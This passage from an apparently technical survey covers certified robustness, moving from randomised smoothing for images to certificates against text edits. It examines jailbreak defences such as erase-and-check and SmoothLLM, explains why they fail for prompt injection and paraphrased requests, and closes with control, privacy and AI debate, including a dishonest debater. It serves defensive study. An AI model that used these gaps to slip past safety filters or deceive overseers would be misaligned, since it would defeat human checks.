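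If the candidate wins 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.989, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.145 instead of 1.16. Sampling reduces the radius only slightly here, but it also limits how large the radius can be. Even if all n votes agree, the lower limit on p_A is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure probability. The table gives the resulting maximum radius for α = 0.001.

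| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | The same for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

More samples raise the ceiling very slowly, so larger radii require more noise.

The failure probability α applies to each certificate, so certifying 50,000 images at α = 0.001 could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes networks with a deterministic Lipschitz guarantee, calls even this rate unsuitable for security-critical uses and objects that lowering it takes many more samples. The formula for unanimous votes suggests a modest increase. Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the ceiling at 100,000 samples from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of samples restores it, though no finite number of samples brings α to zero.

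### Results with transformers

The theorem holds for any network, but the votes yield a useful radius only if the network still classifies the noisy images correctly. Networks trained on clean photographs usually don't, so Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on noisy images. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2. For scale, a change of length 1 could shift each of 1,000 pixel values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

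Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead cleaned the images before classifying them, using a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. For each noisy copy, they found the diffusion step that matched its noise level, removed the noise in a single pass, and gave the result to BEiT-Large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters. They retrained neither model. Delattre and Cao (2025) point out in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* that the certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the transformer together form one base classifier.

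In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer to produce similar internal representations of an image at neighbouring noise levels. They then fine-tuned it to classify noisy images without a separate denoiser.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) keep the denoiser and BEiT but choose the noise level separately for each image. The votes at one image can certify a nearby image only if both receive the same noise level, so they also smooth the network that picks the level. This gives a radius within which the choice stays the same, and the final certificate uses the smaller of this radius and the classifier's. They also formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

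The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that each method classified correctly and certified.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The first two rows use different noise levels for different radii, while the third describes a single system. With σ fixed at 0.5, Sun and colleagues certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2, because their 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.60 at that noise level. With σ = 1, they certified 24.0% at radius 2 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5. Choosing the noise level for each image avoids both weak results, although one of the fixed levels still does better at each of these radii.

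Differences of a few points mean little because Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images and Lei and colleagues 500, which gives each percentage a standard error of up to about two points. The experimental set-up can change the results much more. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0% at radius 1.5, but when Lei and colleagues ran that method with their own choice of classifier and 10,000 samples, it reached at most 28.2%. Lei and colleagues also report beating the method of Carlini and colleagues at every radius, but they compared against a rerun with a smaller classifier. The original figures from Carlini and colleagues, shown in the table, are higher than those of Lei and colleagues at radii 0.5 and 1.

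The denoiser causes some of the remaining errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise, so at high noise levels the transformer receives images unlike those it was trained on. They trained the classifier on the noise patterns that most disrupted its predictions, which raised certified accuracy on three image datasets, including ImageNet.

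Sometimes the denoiser even adds features of the wrong class. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images but left out those that no longer seemed to show the right object. They updated about 1% of the classifier's parameters and certified 39.4% of ImageNet images at radius 2, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues.

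### The price in accuracy and computation

BEiT-Large classifies 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. When Carlini and colleagues used it in a smoothed classifier, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1. This loss has to be reported with the certified figures, because a large radius is worth little by itself. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an unlimited radius, but on CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy would be 10% at every radius.

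Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that speed, the full set of 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). Newer hardware and smaller sample sizes reduce the time. Lei and colleagues needed 6 seconds per image with a mid-sized model and 10,000 samples, and 101 seconds with the deeper model in the table and 100,000 samples. A method that removes noise in several steps and repeats the process for an internal vote took 52 minutes per image.

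Some faster methods give up part of the guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates it on held-out data. Such calibration normally gives a guarantee that holds on average over similar inputs, whereas the sampling procedure limits the failure probability for each input separately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, with much higher certified accuracy. But it passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its radii are reliable only under the assumption that the approximation holds over the whole spread of the noise.

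Predicting a class without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Altering an image within the certified radius cannot change its most probable class, but near the edge of the radius an attacker can bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure often abstains.

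### Changes spread over many coordinates

Gaussian smoothing gives weaker guarantees in the maximum norm. For an input with d coordinates, a Euclidean radius R guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only R/√d, which is R/388 for ImageNet images. The vote probabilities under Gaussian noise cannot guarantee a larger radius in either norm, and the same proof covers both.

Protecting against changes of up to 1/255 in every colour value therefore requires a Euclidean radius of about 1.5, at which Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of ImageNet images. Changes of up to 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the noise level σ would then have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues note that larger versions of an image remain recognisable under more noise, so higher resolution offsets some of this loss if the extra pixels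 repeat the same content.

Inputs without numerical coordinates need another kind of noise. For text, this can mean randomly deleting or masking words.

### The certificate belongs to the vote

Suppose a classifier with one input number answers A everywhere except on a strip 0.001 wide, where it answers B. Near the edge of the strip, a tiny change in the input can change the answer. With σ = 0.5, B never receives more than 0.08% of the votes, so the smoothed classifier answers A everywhere. The formula gives a certified radius of at least 1.57 at every point, including inside the strip.

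A transformer can differ from its smoothed version in the same way. An adversarial image well within the certified radius may still fool the transformer when it runs once without noise. Anyone relying on the certificate has to deploy the whole procedure, including the noise, any denoiser and the vote.

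## What can be guaranteed for language models, whose inputs are discrete?

For text, most available guarantees are that a classifier's label, such as "harmful" or "positive review", will not change under up to a stated number of edits. Some hold for any classifier, including a transformer whose sensitivity is unknown. However, those that rely on a majority vote cover changes to only a few words unless the classifier uses only a small part of the text. None guarantees that the text a model writes is safe.

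### Why a finite constant is not enough

A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length. The edit distance between two prompts is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, and it is at least one if the prompts differ. Any classifier with finite scores therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance on these prompts.

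A Lipschitz constant per edit can still be useless. If the classifier's outputs are probabilities, none of them can change by more than 1, so each has a constant of at most 1 per edit. This constant allows one edit to lower the leading class's probability by 1 and raise another's by 1, which reduces the lead by 2. Since the lead is at most 1, the resulting certificate covers no edits. The same calculation would apply to a lookup table of random answers.

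A good classifier cannot have a very small constant either, because one word can reverse the correct label. "I would recommend this film" and "I would not recommend this film" are one insertion apart and need opposite labels. If the lead of "positive" over "negative" is 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second, one edit changes it by 6. A certificate based on the global constant can then cover one edit to a text only if the text's lead is above 6. If the classifier labels both sentences correctly, no valid certificate can cover every one-word insertion into the first.

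Measuring distances between embeddings does not solve the problem, because users can only change tokens, not move a vector by an arbitrary amount. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token's vector, the certificate covers only the original prompt. The three-layer Yelp classifier that Shi and colleagues verified had an average certified radius of 0.072, so its certificate covers a replacement only if the new word's vector lies about that close to the original word's. Insertions are harder to handle, because adding a word shifts every later word by one position and adds a row to the input matrix, which leaves the ordinary distance between the two inputs undefined.

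Bound propagation also has trouble with edits. Suppose an attacker may replace any one character in a sentence. The smallest box that contains all the altered inputs must allow every character at every position, so it contains every sentence of that length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives this as the reason many earlier verifiers allow only replacements from short lists of synonyms. Certified defences based on synonyms often assume that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will choose, which *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) calls unrealistic.

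### A Lipschitz constant measured in edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived a Lipschitz bound per character edit, using the Levenshtein distance. Their method, LipsLev, covers convolutional classifiers, in which each output position depends only on a short window of characters. The network turns each character into a vector, applies one or more convolutional layers with ReLU, and computes the class scores from the sum of the results over all positions.

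The bound is a product of three factors:

- **Embedding.** The most that one edit can change the sequence of vectors. This is the greatest length of any character's vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger.
- **Convolutions.** For each layer, the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the window. One changed vector can affect only as many outputs as the window has positions.
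- **Output.** The norm of the difference between the weights of the two classes being compared.

The number of edits that the certificate covers is the margin divided by this product, rounded down. For example, with a margin of 2.5 and a bound of 1, no two edits can change the prediction.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a single convolutional layer in their experiments and divided each layer by its own Lipschitz constant, which keeps the whole model's bound at or below 1. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. Figures are percentages, and "attacked" means accuracy against the strongest changes an attack program found.

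| Dataset | Accuracy | Attacked, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Attacked, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.2 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News (news articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |

The Fake-News results come from only 50 articles. On AG-News and SST-2, longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character usually matters less in a longer text.

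The constraint greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, an unconstrained network of the same kind classified 87.2% of sentences correctly but had a bound of 129 and certified none of them. The constrained network classified 66.6% correctly, not far above the 55.7% from always giving the same answer.

For one edit, a defender can also check every altered text, which requires no bound. On AG-News, this meant checking up to 85,686 variants of a text and took about 29 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for LipsLev. The exhaustive check found that 62.1% of the texts were correctly classified and safe from any single edit. LipsLev certified fewer than two-thirds of those texts. Exhaustive checking would work for a transformer too, but the number of variants grows quickly with the number of edits. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10 million variants at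 one edit and about 50 trillion at two.

LipsLev does not extend to transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles: transformers perform poorly on single-character input, tokenisers group characters before they reach the model, and attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Changing one letter can change how the tokeniser splits a word, so one typing error may count as several token edits.

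A finite vocabulary would ease the third obstacle, but attention also lacks the locality that keeps the convolutional bound small. Changing one character affects at most ten outputs of a convolution with a window of ten, while inserting one token can change the output of attention at every position. Any bound that adds up these changes has to grow with the length of the text.

### Certifying a vote by leaving words out

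Randomised smoothing avoids these obstacles if it hides random words in each copy of the input instead of adding Gaussian noise. The certificate is calculated from how often this hides all the altered words.

Take a text of 100 words. Each copy shows the classifier 20 words chosen at random and masks the other 80. If an attacker replaces r words, the share of copies that hide all of them is

ρ = C(100 − r, 20) / C(100, 20),

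where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this formula in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. A copy that hides every altered word looks the same whether it came from the original text or the altered one, so the classifier gives it the same label. The attacker can influence only the remaining share, 1 − ρ, and in the worst case the winning class loses all those votes. Suppose it had 95% of the votes on the original text:

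| Replaced words | Copies that hide all of them | Votes the winner is sure to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% |
| 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 4 | 40% | 35% |

The certificate covers up to two replaced words, because after three the winning class might fall below half the vote. Even a unanimous vote could certify only three replacements. Sampling lowers these figures slightly, as it does in Gaussian smoothing.

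A majority vote over randomly masked copies of a text can be certified against the replacement of one word only if each copy shows less than half of the words. Suppose a classifier refuses harmful requests unless they contain a particular trigger word. If each copy shows 70% of the words, replacing one word with the trigger puts it in about 70% of the copies, so the majority no longer refuses. A certificate based only on the votes can't rule out that the classifier has such a trigger.

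Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report certificates at that rate for Llama-3-8B, which they fine-tuned to decide from masked prompts whether to refuse a request. These certificates result from a mistake in the theorem. The proof requires the winner's lead in the vote to exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and the algorithm require only a lead above 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof allows for a unanimous vote. Accuracy is measured on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.

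| Share of words shown | Reported median radius | Most the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The proof certifies nothing at the settings where the model remains most useful. The mistake doesn't affect the measured results. With 70% of the words shown, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this doesn't bound the success rate of other attacks.

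Masking also keeps every word in its position, so this certificate covers replacements but not insertions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) handles insertions by deleting each word independently with probability p and closing the gaps. If an attacker inserts r words, this removes all of them with probability pʳ, leaving a copy of the original text with words randomly deleted as usual. A class with vote share μ therefore keeps at least pʳμ. For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this stays above one half for up to six inserted words. The corresponding formulas allow 21 deletions, or five edits of any kind.

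Huang, Marchant and colleagues used the method to detect malware, where the input is a sequence of bytes. They certified 91% accuracy against 128 byte edits, running the detector roughly a thousand times per file. With an ordinary majority vote, a radius of 128 requires deleting at least 99.46% of the bytes. A file of one million bytes still has about 5,400 left, but a prompt of 100 words would have about half a word. The theorem applies to both, but only the file has enough redundancy for the vote to stay accurate.

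### Erase-and-check

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of tokens to a harmful request, often at the end. The defender has to prevent only one kind of error, letting a harmful request through. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry in a procedure called erase-and-check. The procedure runs a safety filter on the prompt, then repeatedly removes the last token and rechecks the prompt, removing up to d tokens in total. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the whole prompt harmful.

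The guarantee holds because, if an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter flags that request by itself, erase-and-check also flags the attacked prompt.

This argument does not require noise, voting or a Lipschitz constant. The certified detection rate is also easy to measure, because it is at least the filter's accuracy on harmful requests without any added text. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small classifier they trained for the task. Both figures hold for suffixes of any length up to d.

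A larger d instead costs computation and risks more false alarms, since each extra version gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, the approximate numbers of filter calls are:

| Where the added tokens may be | Filter calls |
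|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | 7 · 10²⁰ |

Even with the small classifier and prompts averaging about 14 tokens, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

Erase-and-check can certify much longer additions than a majority vote can, because it only needs the filter to flag one version of the prompt without the added text. Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the same shortened prompts could certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens. The certificate applies to the filter's verdict. If the system refuses every flagged prompt, the certificate also guarantees a refusal, but only for requests that the filter flags when nothing has been added to them. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the test requests, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

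### SmoothLLM and its successors

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) takes a vote over the model's own responses. It makes several copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20, and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each. The language model responds to every copy, and a separate judge decides whether each response is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM then returns one of the responses whose verdict matches the majority.

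Its certificate assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k characters of the added suffix change. Counting then gives the probability that one random copy defeats the attack, and from that the probability that the vote does. With ties counting in the defender's favour, a vote of ten copies succeeds 99.4% of the time if each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, but only 15% of the time if that probability is 0.3.

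The guarantee therefore depends on a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. Unlike a certificate from Gaussian smoothing, SmoothLLM's theorem covers only attacks already known to be fragile. Consistent with this, Robey and colleagues reduced the success rate of automatically generated suffixes to below 1% on two models, but on Vicuna and GPT-4 they only halved the success rate of an attack that uses fluent language. The random changes also reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

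Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption does not hold strictly even for suffix attacks. On Llama 2, the success rate after k character changes followed the curve

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3% and never reaches zero. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6, and they calculate that ten copies are then typically enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

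This weaker assumption is more realistic, but ε comes from attacks that someone has already run, so a new attack may have a larger ε. The measured rates are also averages over many prompts, while the proof needs a value of ε for each suffix. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of random changes, in which case more votes help, or that one suffix in twenty survives almost all of them, in which case more votes don't help. Kumarappan and Mehrotra caution that they tested only models with 7 billion parameters and that the curve may not hold for other attacks.

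Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step, such as a spelling check or a paraphrase, before the model sees each altered copy. They prove that the vote of N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to one with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and ε = 5%, the required refusal rate is 0.89, although the exact binomial formula shows that 0.70 is enough. The theorem describes how voting amplifies a refusal rate, but it doesn't show that the rate stays that high under attack.

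To fill this gap, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises by at least L for each unit of random change, and they call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast the rate can rise, and the argument needs a lower bound. No smoothness property of the model provides one, so the "guaranteed" defence has no certified radius, although it may work well against the attacks they tested.

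### What remains uncertified

Two long responses from a language model are rarely identical, so a vote over complete texts would seldom have a majority. SmoothLLM and the method of Lin and colleagues therefore vote on a judge's label, which can be wrong. Robey and colleagues note that some judges count a response as a jailbreak when the model merely complains that the prompt makes no sense. When the vote favours answering, Lin and colleagues' method generates a response to the original question, so the judge never checks the text that the user receives.

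These proofs are harder to apply to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Erase-and-check works because the filter flags the harmful request that remains after the added text is removed. In an injection, the remaining document is harmless, so the filter has nothing to flag and the proof gives no guarantee. Random deletion covers inserted text, but certifying a majority vote against 50 inserted words would require deleting more than 98.6% of all words.

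The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. A paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the same purpose, which puts it far outside any certified radius. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six open-weight models in *Breaking the Assumptions* and found that the premises of both erase-and-check and SmoothLLM fail when the harm lies in a request's meaning rather than in added text.

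## What happens to proofs about control, generalisation, privacy and debate?

Proofs in these four fields also use Lipschitz constants, but they limit different things. Control theorems and some generalisation bounds limit how much a network's output can change with its input, and the huge Lipschitz bounds for transformers make these results useless. Private training needs a limit on how fast the loss changes with the weights, which it can impose by clipping each example's gradient. Proofs about debate limit how strongly a conclusion depends on the answers that support it, so the transformer's own Lipschitz constant hardly matters there.

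### A controller in a feedback loop

A controller measures a physical system, called the plant, and chooses actions that change the next measurements. An error can therefore travel round the loop and grow. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, measured over the signal's whole duration. The small-gain theorem rules out runaway errors if the plant's gain times the controller's gain is below 1. For a plant with gain 5, the theorem requires a controller with gain below 0.2.

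Take a plant whose state x starts at zero and follows

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + u(t) + d(t),

where u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance. A constant push of 1 drives the state towards 5, which is the plant's gain. With a controller of gain 0.1, the sizes of the signals satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ 5 · (0.1‖x‖ + ‖d‖), so ‖x‖ is at most 10‖d‖. At a gain of 0.2 the guarantee is lost, and rightly so. The controller u = 0.2x turns the plant into x(t+1) = x(t) + d(t), in which disturbances add up for ever.

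The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The controller u = −0.8x has four times the permitted gain, but the loop is stable because the controller cancels the plant's dependence on its previous state. The theorem ignores the sign of the feedback, so its condition must cover the worst case. An unstable plant such as x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t) has no finite gain, so the theorem applies only after another controller has stabilised the plant.

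If a controller reacts only to the current measurement, and outputs zero when that measurement is zero, its gain is at most its Lipschitz constant. A transformer usually reads a window of past measurements, so each measurement influences several actions. With a window of w measurements, the gain can be √w times the Lipschitz constant. For a plant with a gain of 5 and a window of 100, the Lipschitz bound would have to be below 0.02 to guarantee a loop gain below 1. A bound of 10²⁶⁴, like the one Newhouse and colleagues report for a language model, would be enough only if the plant shrank every signal by a factor of more than 10²⁶⁴.

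### Transformer controllers

In *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026) use a conventional optimiser, rather than the transformer, to stabilise the plant. The optimiser repeatedly plans a short trajectory and carries out the first action. The transformer only adjusts the costs that the optimiser minimises.

Their proof follows two runs of the system and bounds how fast they approach each other. With the costs held fixed, the distance between the plant's states shrinks by a factor ρ at each step. With the measurements held fixed, the distance between the transformer's internal states shrinks by a factor A. Let g₁ be the effect of the transformer's state on the plant and g₂ the effect of the plant on the transformer. The combined loop is stable if

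(1 − ρ)(1 − A) > g₁ · g₂.

For ρ = 0.9 and A = 0.5, the product of the two coupling gains must be less than 0.05. The proof shows that runs converge to within a distance of each other that depends on the size of the disturbances.

The transformer satisfies A < 1 only under tight limits. Marino and colleagues bound A by a product of three factors, one each for the feed-forward layers, layer normalisation and attention. They compute the bound with the layer normalisation constant ε set to about 0.1, because small values make the bound very pessimistic. With a learned scale of 1, the normalisation factor is then about 6.3, so the product of the other two must be less than 0.16. With the common ε of 10⁻⁵, that product would have to be less than 0.0016. The calculation is valid only if the network also runs with the larger ε of about 0.1.

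During training, a penalty pushes the network towards the stability condition, but the trained network may still violate it. The penalty also approximates the plant's part of the condition to save computation. Guaranteeing stability for a particular trained controller would require a proved bound on every quantity in the condition's inequality.

In simulations where four robots had to swap places under noise, the controller trained with the full condition had no collisions in 15 runs. A version trained only to keep the transformer itself stable collided in 5 of 15, so the coupling terms seem to matter. But no collisions in 15 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as 18%.

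*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) gives both a worst-case proof and a statistical one for a transformer that imitates optimal controllers. The systems being controlled are linear, so the optimal action is known exactly. The worst-case proof defines a region that the state never leaves, provided the transformer's errors stay below a constant. That constant is the largest action the transformer could output plus the largest correct action, suitably scaled. It does not depend on how well the transformer has learned, so an untrained network with the same limits on its weights would have the same guarantee. The paper does not evaluate the constants.

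Their statistical certificate needs no Lipschitz constant. For a linear plant with quadratic costs, a controller's excess cost equals a weighted sum of its squared deviations from the optimal actions, apart from a term for the final state that can only lower the cost. Each simulated run therefore yields one number. For each of 28 systems, they took the largest excess in 200 runs as a threshold, then counted how many of 1,000 new runs exceeded it. If none did, the probability that a run exceeds the threshold is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

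For 20 of the 28 systems, the threshold was below 10% of the optimal cost, and for all 28 the probability of exceeding it was at most 3.1%. Some certificates are still weak, such as the one for an inverted pendulum, whose threshold allows a cost of 12 times the optimum. All the certificates cover 500 time steps and starting conditions drawn from a stated distribution, so they guarantee nothing if someone picks the worst starting point.

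### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error on new data from the same source. In 2017, Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved one for feed-forward classifiers that depends on the product of the layers' spectral norms. Leaving out logarithms, it has the form

gap ≲ B · S · C / (γ√n),

where B is the size of the inputs, S the product of the spectral norms, γ the margin on the training data, n the number of training examples, and C a term for how each layer's weights are distributed. S enters because a steep network can fit its training data in many more ways than a flat one.

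S is the product-rule bound on the Lipschitz constant, so this generalisation bound is loose wherever that rule is. An analogous bound for transformers would also need constants for attention and normalisation. If the resulting product were 10²⁶⁴ and every other term were 1, the bound on the error rate would fall below 100% only with more than 10⁵²⁸ training examples. With fewer, it would be vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

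A large constant weakens a bound less when it appears inside a logarithm. Bin Mohaya and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound, which depends on how fast the transformer's output changes with its weights. The proof covers the space of possible weights with a fine grid, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of grid points. Suppose this logarithm is about 7 per weight when the constant is 1. A constant of 10²⁶⁴ adds 264 · ln 10, or about 608, per weight, which multiplies the training data needed by roughly 90. That is a large increase, but the number of weights contributes as much to making such a bound vacuous.

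Compression-based bounds drop the assumption altogether. Fix a code for describing models before looking at the data. If the trained model takes k bits in this code and its loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ √((k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For one model chosen in advance, this is the ordinary sampling error of an average. The term with k accounts for choosing among all the models that the code can describe. The argument does not depend on how a model reacts to its inputs.

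With 10 million independent documents, a model of one million bits has a gap of at most about 0.19. A model with 100 million weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 billion bits, and the same formula gives 7.4, which is vacuous. A useful bound therefore needs a much shorter description of the model. Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues found such descriptions for GPT-2-sized models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They restricted training to a small set of directions in weight space, so that the trained weights could be encoded in fewer bits. They also mixed each prediction with a uniform one, because a language model's loss is otherwise unbounded.

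The models in that work were compressed so heavily that they wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents, which makes the sample size n far larger and allows milder compression, and they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. These bounds concern average next-token loss. No generalisation bound of this kind covers a prompt designed to cause a failure, because such a prompt is not a random draw from the training source.

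### Private training

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. It holds if adding or removing any one training example barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular model, so that an observer of the model learns little about whether the example was there. The standard method, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced for neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), works as follows at each step:

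1. Compute the gradient g of the loss for each example in a random batch.
2. Clip it to a maximum length c, by multiplying it by c/‖g‖ if it is longer than c.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate, and update the weights with the result.

One example can change the sum by at most c, so an observer would have to distinguish two sums, with and without the example, that differ by at most 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The total privacy loss depends on σ, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch. If a transformer produces a gradient of length 10⁶ on some example, clipping reduces that length to c. The privacy proof therefore holds even for a network with no Lipschitz constant of any kind, for much the same reason as the proof for randomised smoothing does.

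Clipping preserves only the privacy proof. Theorems about how low a loss private training will reach often assume that the loss is Lipschitz, so for a transformer they may not apply or may give vacuous bounds.

Clipping also takes extra memory or computation, because it needs the length of every example's gradient, and it distorts the average gradient. Louis Béthune and colleagues avoid it in *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) by building the network so that they can prove a limit on the length of any example's gradient. They set the noise in proportion to that limit, which is a Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the weights. If the limit is wrong, the noise may be too small and the privacy proof fails.

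A huge limit keeps the proof valid but ruins the training. As Newhouse and colleagues point out, sensitivity to a layer's weights depends on how sensitive the later layers are to their inputs. For a weight matrix W that multiplies a vector h, the gradient is at most as long as

‖h‖ · (Lipschitz constant of everything after W, including the loss).

If the best available bound for the later layers is 10¹⁰⁰, the noise must be of that order, and the noisy update carries no information about the data. The method therefore needs a network with a small proved bound, while the clipped version works with an ordinary transformer.

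### Debate when human judgements vary

Debate is a proposed way for people to check AI work that is too long or too hard to check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a human settles one small part of the dispute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) examines when this leads to the right verdict even though the honest debater has limited computing power.

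The work is modelled as a procedure M with T steps, some of which require a yes-or-no judgement from a person. For example, in a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, one step is for a person to judge whether each study has a clear methodological flaw.

The debate proof needs a Lipschitz assumption because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. If they did, debater A would write out every step, debater B would point to a wrong one, and the judge would check it with a single question. Instead, each question has some probability of being answered "yes", and a dishonest A can misstate every probability by a tiny amount. No single error is large enough to detect, but errors of about 1/T in each of T steps can add up to a different conclusion.

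Definition 6.1 in the paper limits this accumulation. Let O stand for the human judgements, and O(z) for the answer to question z. The procedure M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and any other set of answer probabilities O′,

|P[M says yes with O] − P[M says yes with O′]| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

The debate then runs through the steps of M in order:

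1. A states the probability that the next bit in the record of M's work is 1. For a question to a human, this is the probability of "yes".
2. A and B each supply a random number, without seeing the other's, and the two together decide the bit according to the stated probability. Neither can steer the outcome if the other is honest.
3. B accepts the step or stops the debate.
4. If B stops, the judge has people answer the disputed question many times. A loses if the observed share of "yes" differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(600K).
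5. If B never stops, the last bit is the verdict.

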